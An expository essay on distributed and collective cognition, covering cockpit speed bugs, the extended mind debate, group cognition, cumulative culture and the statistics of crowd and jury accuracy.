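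About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, he opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with no slats or flaps extended, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15°, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40°. He puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four pointers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial to these speeds.

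Later, as the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next setting and the other pilot moves the lever. They only have to know what each bug means and see how close the needle is to it, so neither has to recall a number.

A fifth pointer, the orange "salmon bug", marks the target speed for the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying has to speak up if the speed is more than 5 knots off target. The base of the bug is about 10 knots wide, so instead of subtracting, he can check whether the needle is pointing at any part of it. Boeing's engineers gave the bug this width on another plane to make it easy to find without hiding too much of the scale. They hadn't foreseen that pilots would measure with it. When the pilot who isn't flying calls out a deviation, the pilot flying can hear it without looking away from the approach.

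Hutchins says that speed bugs replace the task of remembering a speed with looking at a dial. He says they are not memory aids, because they don't improve anyone's memory. He concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers, since the crew creates a representation, leaves it in place, and uses it later to guide their actions. The pilots may well remember the speeds too, but Hutchins admits he can't tell how well or for how long.

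The speeds are on the card and both dials, and the pilots have said them aloud, so a copying mistake is easy to find. A mistake at the source is harder to catch because the copies all agree. The card shows the weight it is meant for and normally sits just below the weight display, so either pilot can see whether it is the wrong card. But if the weight display is wrong, every copy of the speeds will be wrong.

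The bugs would also help a pilot flying alone, who counts here as a single agent with a tool. A second pilot can also keep watch and check the settings. Hutchins's account, which he calls somewhat stylised, explains how these benefits arise but doesn't measure them. Measuring them would require comparing landings with and without the bugs, and with one pilot and two.

### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998, arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They say we should call a process cognitive, wherever it happens, if we would call it cognitive inside the head.

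In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga. They apply this only to information that is reliably available, easy to reach, and automatically trusted. Speed bugs nearly meet these conditions, but the pilots must check them against the card and each other's dials before relying on them.

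Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that coupling a tool to a thinker doesn't make the tool part of the thinking. A heater can make the mercury rise in a thermometer without being part of the thermometer. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks in a notebook mean something only because people gave them meaning. Human memory also has patterns that notebooks lack. For example, people tend to recall the first and last items on a list best. Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* reports their further complaint that if every process that contributes to intelligent behaviour counts as cognitive, then calling it "cognitive" is merely relabelling, and many chemical processes in the brain would qualify.

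Adams and Aizawa are right about coupling, but Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument depends on the notebook's role, not just its connection to Otto. The dispute is then about how much detail to include in that role. The notebook counts as memory if memory is whatever stores information and makes it available later, but not if memory must show the human pattern of recall. The stricter definition would also mean that an alien who recalled every item on a list equally well had no memory, which seems wrong. No experiment on Otto could settle this, because both sides agree about what he does.

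Hutchins has noted that accounts of extended cognition typically start with a brain that recruits resources around it, whereas he starts with the whole crew. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he repeats his charge that cognitive science, his own field, made a category error by attributing to processes inside a person what the person and their surroundings do together. For example, someone who multiplies large numbers on paper is following rules that a computer could follow, but this doesn't show that their brain works like a computer.

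Generative AI makes the boundary harder to draw because it adds content the user never supplied, while Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it. In *Generative midtended cognition*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the word "midtended" for creative work that lies between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes.

### Do groups have minds of their own?

Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone applied the same kind of test to groups in 2010. They argued that a group performs a cognitive process if it does something that would count as that process in one person's head. They looked at particular abilities, mainly memory and problem solving, rather than defining cognition in general. In their view, the best evidence is an ability that the group has and its members lack. This ability should come from interaction and a division of roles, and should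 help explain what the group does. Ludwig goes through their four examples.

People who walk between buildings across a lawn prefer short routes, but they also prefer ground that others have already walked on. Under the right conditions, their trails come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and none of the walkers is trying to solve it.

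**Colouring a network.** Each person in a network has to choose a colour that differs from their neighbours' colours. Groups usually succeed, and they do so faster when people can see only their immediate neighbours' choices. (Hutchins reached a similar conclusion with computer simulations of communicating neural networks, in which more communication wasn't always better.)

In one experiment, 106 players in 18 groups each picked a number from 0 to 50, and each group's numbers had to add up to a hidden total. Over repeated games, some players learned to change their numbers a lot and others to hold theirs steady, and the groups improved. But smaller groups did better than larger ones, and if one person plays alone and is told exactly how far off the first guess was, they need at most two rounds.

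Members of a group can share the work of remembering. When people learn to assemble a radio together, each remembers part of the job and who knows the rest. They do better than groups whose members trained separately.

Ludwig replies that none of this requires a group mind. Solving a problem, in the ordinary sense, means having its solution as a goal and trying to reach it, and the walkers have no such goal. If university planners adjusted the lawn to get short paths, the planners solved the problem. If nobody did, there was no problem to solve. If solving a problem didn't require a goal, the walkers would count as problem solvers wherever they went, because any set of paths would be the answer to some problem.

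The people colouring a network do share a goal, so Ludwig needs a different argument for them. He looks at what it means to say "We lifted the piano." If everyone lifted it separately, there was a different lifting for each person. If they lifted it together, then

there is one lifting *e* such that each of us is an agent of *e*.

The sentence refers to several agents and one event, not to a further agent made up of them all. Ludwig reads "We solved the puzzle" in the same way. A single person who solved the colouring problem might need to plan and backtrack, but it doesn't follow that a group that solves it has planned as a group. If it did, people who lift a piano together would also form an extra agent with its own intentions.

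Ludwig accepts that a group mind is possible in principle, but he argues that these examples provide no evidence of one, and he seems to be right. But he uses "solve" and "remember" in their ordinary sense, which involves goals and beliefs. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone could give up that sense and claim only that the same models of information processing work for groups and individuals. Ludwig thinks this would be a retreat, because they set out to show that groups have mental properties we already recognise. The weaker claim would still be useful to anyone who wants to predict what a group will do.

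### A school of fish looks for shade

Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* describes 2013 experiments by Berdahl and colleagues in which patches of light and shade moved around the fish. A shiner on its own did only slightly better than chance at staying in the shade. Schools did much better, and their performance improved with size.

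Each shiner senses only the brightness where it is and swims more slowly in dark water. This rule gives it no direction to swim in. But shiners also stay close to their neighbours, so when the fish on one side of the school reach a darker patch and slow down, the rest turn towards them, much as a cart turns when the wheels on one side hit mud. Once inside the patch, all the fish slow down and bunch together.

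The school therefore has an ability that none of its fish has alone. Theiner contrasts the fish with honeybees choosing a nest site, where each scout can judge a site for itself and the colony pools these imperfect judgements. Pooling makes the bees more accurate at something each scout can already do to some extent, whereas a single fish can hardly follow the shade at all.

By the definition of representation used here, the school also has a representation that no single fish has. The difference in speed between its two sides stands for the direction of darker water and guides the turn. Ludwig would probably reply that this difference carries information only in the way tree rings carry information about a tree's age. For him, a genuine representation must be capable of error. But if a few sick fish slow down in bright water, the school may turn towards them and away from the shade. A defender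 of group cognition could call this a mistake by the school. Ludwig could answer that the school only acts as if it had a belief, and that there is no need to suppose it has one because simple rules like these explain its behaviour.

The fish experiments show that a group can do something its members can't, which is more than Ludwig's piano example shows. Theiner himself separates the claim that groups behave intelligently from the stronger claim that they have cognitive states of their own, and the experiments support only the first. They also don't show that the task needs a group. A single fish could follow the shade if it remembered how bright the water was a moment ago and compared that with the brightness now. The school can make the comparison without memory because its members are in different places at the same time.

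### What holds on either view

Whether or not a crew has a mind, its performance can't be predicted from tests of its members alone. A pilot who forgets the landing speeds may fly well with speed bugs, and a crew of excellent pilots may do badly with a card that is hard to read. For the same reason, a crew's success doesn't show how much any one member understands. A researcher comparing one person with a team should give both the same instruments. Otherwise, the researcher may credit the team with what the instruments contribute.

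The division of work also affects which errors the crew can catch. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the bearing observers the whole compass instead of the small part they normally see. The observers would notice more of their own implausible readings, but they may also become more likely to see what they expect. Some ships have an evaluator, who watches the process but does none of the calculations. The evaluator may catch more errors than a busy team would, but might catch some of them later than a person doing the work, and the team has one fewer person to do that work. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

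Designers who automate one step should therefore find out what else that step does. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge*, which examines the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, concludes that automation creates new ways for errors to occur, as well as replacing human work with machine work, and can delay people in noticing that something is wrong. On the *Palau*, a data link from the sighting device to the chart would be faster than the intercom and would eliminate misheard digits. But the recorder would no longer read the bearings aloud, so nobody would overhear a wrong one.

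## How much human ability depends on knowledge inherited from others?

People rely heavily on knowledge that others worked out before them, and usually understand only a small part of it. A plotter on a Navy ship uses a chart based on surveys he didn't do and a protractor he didn't design. He probably understands even less about the things he uses outside his trade, and he may not realise it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

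In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their own understanding of 48 items on a seven-point scale. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants gave lower ratings after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

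A lower rating shows that people knew less than they had thought, but not how much they knew. Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge more directly by asking them to choose the correct picture of a bicycle. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that in one of her studies over a quarter of participants put the chain in the wrong place, and in another 43% did. One of the wrong pictures had a chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle very hard to steer. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

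*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses the objection that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. This confusion could explain some of the drop in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, although they had taught participants what deep understanding meant. It doesn't explain Lawson's results, because choosing a picture doesn't involve rating one's own understanding.

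### Knowing who knows

*Individual Representation in a Community of Knowledge* (Rabb, Fernbach and Sloman, 2019) argues that people know the detailed causes of things in only a few domains. Elsewhere they have a coarse model, with markers showing that the details are available in other people's heads or in the world. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (Sloman, Patterson and Barbey, 2021) calls such a marker a pointer if it indicates where to find the knowledge, and a placeholder if it doesn't. A taxpayer with an accountant's number has a pointer. Someone who says "they landed on the moon" without knowing who "they" were has little more than a placeholder. Sloman and colleagues suspect that most of the knowledge people use is in the form of placeholders.

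A pointer to someone else's knowledge, such as which plumber to call, is also a representation, and it takes up far less memory than knowing how to fix the toilet. But people may mistake the pointer for the knowledge itself, which is how Sloman and colleagues explain the illusion of explanatory depth.

According to a Brown University press release (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb ran four web experiments in which nearly 700 volunteers read short news items about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. The volunteers rated their own understanding higher when the item said that scientists understood the phenomenon, even though it explained nothing. Their ratings did not rise when they were told that the scientists' knowledge was inaccessible. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China too.

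Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 people, using humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water. Understanding scores, based on five-point ratings, averaged 3.11 when scientists could explain the phenomenon and 2.70 when they couldn't. Jones and Haga also asked participants whether they had received an explanation. Nobody had, but scores on this question were 3.21 and 2.54, an even larger difference. Jones and Haga take this as evidence that participants hadn't misread the items, since misreaders would have reported an explanation in both cases. But a hasty reader who sees that scientists "have thoroughly explained" the stalactites could easily think the explanation was in the text. Participants spent about four minutes on the whole survey, so careless reading may account for part of the effect.

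These experiments show that people divide up knowledge, but not that they have to. Anyone who doesn't know how a toilet works can look inside one, and they could learn how any other single device on Rozenblit and Keil's list works. Nobody has time to learn about everything they use, so dividing up the knowledge saves a great deal of effort. A harder question is whether one person could have worked out how to make these devices from nothing.

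### Stranded explorers

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no human is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They attribute human success to cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations until it is more than one person could invent in a lifetime.

Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, who hunted caribou with bows. A good bow is usually long and made of elastic wood, but these Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they had to make short bows, which bend more sharply and break more easily. To compensate, they made bows that were thin from front to back, wide near the centre, and curved backward when unstrung so that they stored more energy. Wood is weak when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of the bow, which stretches when the bow is drawn. A newcomer would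 have to discover all this while also learning to make caribou-skin clothes, seal-fat lamps and snow houses, and to ambush seals at their breathing holes.

Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The crew eventually abandoned the ships, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

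Comparing the Franklin and Amundsen expeditions resembles the test of whether an agent lacks intelligence or something else. Amundsen's men had knowledge that Franklin's lacked, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Franklin had 129 men to feed, while Amundsen's party numbered seven. The Inuit themselves lived in small groups in the area, so even if Franklin's men had learned to hunt seals, they might not have caught enough for everyone.

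Robert Burke's expedition across Australia in 1860 is less open to this objection, because only four men made the final journey. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how the four set out with six pack animals and twelve weeks of food, and were eating the animals after about ten weeks. Aboriginal people living in the same area knew how to catch the local fish and remove the poison from seeds before making bread. Burke and his second-in-command, William Wills, lacked this knowledge and died.

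Boyd and colleagues also point to groups that lost technologies. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears, or bows and arrows. They remembered these tools but couldn't make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. This is stronger evidence than the explorers' deaths because the Polar Inuit already knew how to live in the Arctic, had decades to experiment, and knew what they were trying to build.

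### Why copying alone doesn't help

In the simplest evolutionary models, a species doesn't benefit if its members can copy each other instead of learning everything for themselves, because copiers get information without producing any.

Suppose knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 points, and anyone who works it out alone loses 3. If everyone works it out alone, everyone gets 7. The first person to copy avoids that loss and gets nearly 10, so copying spreads. But suppose the environment changes in one generation out of ten, making all earlier knowledge useless. As copying spreads, more people copy from others who copied, and the information gets older. By the time 74% of people copy, a copier is right only 70% of the time and also averages 7 points. Nobody gains by switching, and the average is the same as if nobody had ever copied.

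Copying does raise the average if people can choose when to do it. Suppose half the people happen to see a useful clue and lose only 1 point by learning, while the others lose 5. If everyone learned alone, the average would still be 7. If those with a clue learn and the rest copy, the learners get 9, the copiers average about 8.2, and neither group would gain by switching. The overall average is then about 8.6.

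Boyd and colleagues describe two other ways copying can help. One is that it lets small improvements accumulate, because improving a fairly good bow is easier than designing one from scratch. Suppose a bow has three adjustable features and is 10 steps from the best design. A random change of 1 step improves it about 48% of the time, but a random change of 19 steps does so only 2.5% of the time. A learner who starts from a grandparent's bow can make small changes, and the next generation can continue from there.

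People can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing why that person succeeds. A boy whose uncle has a better bow may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, though only the plaiting makes it better. If he copies the plaiting from one person and the shape from another, he may end up with a better bow than either of theirs without having invented anything.

### Do people need to understand what they copy?

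Steven Pinker, John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and others hold that humans live in a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive in so many places mainly because they can reason about cause and effect. In a passage that Boyd and colleagues quote, Pinker says that people use mental models of the world to invent tools and traps and to extract poisons, then test and refine these inventions within their own lifetimes. He and his allies accept that people learn from one another, but see this mainly as a way to share the effort of making discoveries. On their view, at least some people should understand why a successful technique works.

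People often don't seem to understand why the practices they inherit work. Fijian women follow taboos against eating certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which protect them from fish poisoning. They agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. With bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, reasoning from experience could even be harmful. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that cyanide can do serious harm over time in amounts too small to taste. A cook who shortened the process and tasted the result would conclude that the extra work was unnecessary.

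The history of the kayak keel supports Pinker more than Boyd and colleagues suggest. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't fire them from kayaks, which veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate modelled on European ships' rudders, which didn't work very well either. Younger hunters copied the plate, but were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline. This kept the kayaks steady enough for shooting, and hunters improved the design over the next 50 years. The crucial step was an accident and the improvement took generations, but the younger hunters were copying a device that Reimer had arrived at by identifying the problem, guessing at a solution, and testing it.

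*Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a design can improve without anyone understanding it. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each, and each person after the first saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds.

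Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but placing some off-centre can give it a better start. The wheels got faster along the chains of participants, but later participants were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory. This didn't speed up improvement, because most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer designs.

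François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) argue in *The Elephant in the Room* that technological culture accumulates because people have a special ability for technical reasoning, or reasoning about the physical properties of tools and objects. Much of this reasoning is hard to put into words, so a participant in the wheel experiment might choose sensible changes without being able to say why. The prediction test partly answers this objection because it didn't require words. But a participant might understand the wheel well enough to choose the next adjustment without being able to compare two unfamiliar wheels.

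The wheel also had only four weights to move, participants could tell at once from the measured speed whether a change had helped, and the experimenters had chosen the problem. Under these conditions, a chain of people can improve a design that none of them understands. Reimer had to find the problem himself and think of attaching something to the kayak, and the wheel experiment tested neither of these steps.

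### Children and apes

If humans succeed mainly through general intelligence, young children should outperform apes at every kind of task, but if they succeed mainly by learning from others, the difference should appear first in social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

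| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall, but scored about twice as high on social ones. The overall social score is the average of the last three rows. Much of the social gap comes from copying, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without copying, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, though copying is also the skill that matters most to the cultural explanation.

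Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, but they also mention the possibility that humans are better at reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children were also better at some physical tasks with hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which cup contained the reward. A general ability like this would fit Pinker's view fairly well.

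Later studies cast doubt on how well the tests measure general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. If the tests barely separate monkeys from apes, a tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence about which is more intelligent.

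The results also don't show that the social difference is innate, since the children had already spent two and a half years among people. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that the difference originates in the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore alone, while human babies are alert but can't yet move around, so they watch their carers and learn from them.

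Social learning and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species of orangutan in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean one. A species with more chances to learn from others may benefit more from a brain that learns well, and such a brain may also help an animal learn alone. If so, culture and intelligence may have worked together to make humans successful.

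### How groups keep what they know

A skill survives in a group as long as at least one person in each generation masters it. Suppose each learner has a 70% chance of mastering kayak building. In a group of two, the chance that both fail is 9%, so the skill has only a 39% chance of lasting ten generations. In a group of eight, the chance is over 99.9%. This assumes that people fail independently, which would not be true in an epidemic like the one in Greenland.

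In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people playing a computer game saw demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then made their own, and could learn from other group members between attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

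But a group of 16 makes eight times as many attempts as a group of two. One player with as many attempts as the whole group of 16 and a record of the results might do just as well. The experiment shows that larger groups preserve more when each person has limited time, as people normally do.

Researchers dispute whether population size explains changes in the cultural complexity of real societies. Boyd and colleagues cite Tasmania, where tools became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* that the models behind such explanations work only under implausible conditions and conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The number of people may matter less than who meets whom. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) emphasise in *The origins of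 human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers often move between camps and live with people who aren't their relatives, which gives ideas more chances to spread and combine.

Whom people learn from also matters. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Cognitive Algorithms Preserved by Selective Social Learning in Experimental Populations*, had 3,450 people look for ways to sort a sequence whose order they couldn't see. There were 20 populations of 12 generations, and each generation passed its methods on to the next. A few people discovered efficient sorting methods that computer scientists already knew, but these were complex and hard to pass on. In populations where learners couldn't choose their teachers, simpler, less efficient methods often replaced them. The efficient methods survived where learners could choose.

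Individuals discovered the good methods in this experiment, so it doesn't support the idea that groups do all the inventing. But a discovery that one person in a hundred makes is of little use to the other ninety-nine unless they can recognise and learn it. The experiment made both fairly easy. Outside a laboratory, a person may succeed through luck or some other skill, and people who copy that person may pick up mistakes along with skills.

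### Would any intelligent agent need a culture?

The evidence that humans need culture is strong, even if the explorers are weaker evidence than Boyd and colleagues suggest. But it doesn't show that every intelligent agent would need culture. People die and can't copy their brains, which are two of the limits Griffiths uses to explain human intelligence. Culture lets others continue a person's work after that person dies, but an agent that lived for thousands of years and kept good records could keep building on its own work.

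Complex designs don't always require culture either. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, point out that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of species with no cultural learning and limited intelligence. Natural selection among termites, for instance, produced the termite mound. Culture's advantage is that it produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution can. Both processes keep small improvements and build on them, which can happen without the improvements passing between minds.

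A single agent would still need enough chances to try things. If 100 hunters each test one new bow a year for 40 years, they run 4,000 tests. One equally skilled hunter would need 4,000 years to do the same. Thinking faster wouldn't help him much if each bow took a year of hunting to judge. He could catch up by running many tests at once, or by understanding bows well enough to predict most of the results. Pinker emphasises the second option, which might work much better for an agent with stronger reasoning than for a human.

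An experiment would show that such an agent needs a culture only if the agent did worse than a whole chain of people despite having as many attempts as the chain and a complete record of the results. In the wheel experiment, each chain made 25 attempts, so the fair comparison is with one person who makes all 25. If that person did as well, the chain's advantage would come from the number of attempts. The chain might do better because newcomers bring fresh ideas, but one person might get the same benefit by deliberately starting again from a different design. Even if the chain clearly did better, the result would apply only to people, because another kind of agent might not get stuck in the same way.

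The agent would also have to start without inherited knowledge, which is difficult to arrange. A modern chemist could find a safe way to prepare manioc by measuring the cyanide, without following any local tradition, but she would be relying on centuries of chemistry. Language models can't settle the question either, because they learn from text that people wrote.

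## When do groups of people outperform their best member?

Groups of people usually do better than their average member, but they beat their best member only under fairly demanding conditions. The best member here is the most accurate one over many tasks, whom the group could in principle have picked in advance to do the job alone.

### What a group has more of, and what it pays

*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a group has more of than an individual: sensory information, memory, processing and possible actions. A flock of homing pigeons sees more than one bird does, and its members may remember different routes home. Each bird processes information in its own brain, and the birds influence one another in flight. If each bird can fly in any of eight directions, three birds have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 joint choices.

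Extra senses can help a group even if its members don't coordinate how they use them. Suppose each of 20 meerkats looks up for predators a tenth of the time, at random moments. At least one of them is then looking 88% of the time, and each can still spend most of its day feeding.

The costs come from coordination and cooperation. Signals take time and energy, and each carries a limited amount of information. Some work is also hard to divide. Chimpanzees hunt together, but two of them can't easily share cracking a nut with a stone. Members may also want different things or leave the effort to others. Groups of selfish animals detect fewer predators than cooperative groups do. Pigeons partly avoid this problem, because a bird can't fly with the flock without influencing its route.

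In ants, whether a group chooses better than an individual depends on the task. When a colony needs a new nest, scouts that like a site recruit other ants to inspect it, and the colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one site. Pilgrim and colleagues report experiments in which colonies chose better than lone ants when the sites were hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference was easy to see. A colony can do worse because a few early scouts can misjudge a site and recruit others before better assessments come in.

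The groups in these comparisons had more resources than the individuals, since a colony has far more eyes and legs than one ant. Pilgrim and colleagues regard extra resources as the fundamental reason groups do better. They add that a group's structure can lead to new methods, as with the fish that find shade only as a school. But they don't show that one agent with the same resources as a group would do worse.

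### Why averaging works, and when it stops

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent, average out to zero in the long run, and have the same variance σ². The sum of their errors has variance *n*σ². To get the average they divide the sum by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*², so the average has an error variance of

σ²/*n*.

If 25 people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and their guesses have a standard deviation of 100 sweets, their average has a standard deviation of only 20. The closest guess will usually still beat the average, since it is typically off by about 5 sweets and the average by about 16, but nobody knows beforehand whose guess it will be.

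People's errors are often correlated, because they have read the same things or look at the jar from the same side. If any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*.

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of 25 guesses has a standard deviation of 48, compared with 20 if the guesses were independent. About four independent guessers would do as well, and a million correlated guessers would do no better than five independent ones. If everyone underestimates the jar by 50 sweets because they can't see the middle, their average will be 50 too low however many people guess.

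A crowd can also be less accurate than an expert. Suppose the expert's guesses have a standard deviation of 10, everyone else's have a standard deviation of 30, and all the guesses are independent. The average of the expert's guess and one other person's has a standard deviation of about 16, which is worse than the expert's alone. It takes eight others before the plain average beats the expert, with a standard deviation of 9.5. But if the expert's guess gets nine times the weight of the other person's, one other person is enough to reach 9.5.

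Groups gain a great deal from knowing which members are good at the task. Pigeons seem to do this to some extent, since more experienced birds have more influence on the flock's route. The flock averages the birds' preferred directions when they differ only a little, but follows a leader or splits up when they differ a lot. This makes sense because a route halfway between two good ones may be bad.

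### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out a similar result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose each of three jurors is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows, if each juror is right more than half the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

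The theorem usually assumes that all jurors are equally good, so it doesn't cover a jury with one outstanding member. If one juror is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the court would do better to rely on the best juror alone. It takes about 40 jurors at 60% to match one at 90%. The votes also have to be independent. If every juror believes the same witness, and the witness is right 60% of the time, a jury of any size is right 60% of the time.

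Something like a vote can work without anyone organising it. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk by Jessica Flack about monkeys that signal submission to others they think are stronger. Each monkey has seen only some of the fights, but the signals together give a more accurate picture of who would win. Monkeys can use it to avoid fights they would lose, and the strongest few can break up other monkeys' fights more confidently.

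### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published what they called a theorem that "diversity trumps ability", along with a computer simulation. Page later wrote that the claim was true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is trivial and that the simulation doesn't support the conclusion.

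In the theorem, a problem solver is a rule that moves from a starting place to one at least as good, and applying the rule again changes nothing. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes stops short of the best place, that whenever one does, another can find an improvement from there, and that one solver is better on average than any other.

Two hypothetical climbers, Ava and Bo, start on one of four ledges at heights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. Ava can climb from ledge 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, but gets stuck on ledge 3. Bo can climb from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but gets stuck on ledge 2. Averaged over the four starting points, Ava reaches 3.5 metres and Bo reaches 3. Two copies of Ava do no better than one, because both get stuck on ledge 3. Ava and Bo together always reach the top, because each can carry on from where the other gets stuck.

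The theorem compares a random group with the best members of a huge random pool. The pool contains many copies of each solver, so its best members are all copies of Ava, while a large enough random group will almost certainly include both Ava and Bo. Thompson objects that this does little more than restate the assumptions. She adds that the theorem can't guide hiring, since employers don't choose from pools containing many copies of the same person. Ten people are unlikely to duplicate each other's work the way ten copies of one algorithm would. The theorem is also false as originally stated, because Hong and Page forgot to rule out ties between places.

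These objections are correct, but the ledges still illustrate that a second solver helps only where it can do something the first can't, and being good on average doesn't guarantee that it can.

The simulation has 2,000 places in a circle, each with a random value. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, so there are 6,840 possible solvers. The solver (12, 4, 13) checks the place 12 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4, then 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps helps. Ten solvers chosen at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers, and Thompson got the same result when she repeated the simulation.

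Thompson attributes the random groups' advantage to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

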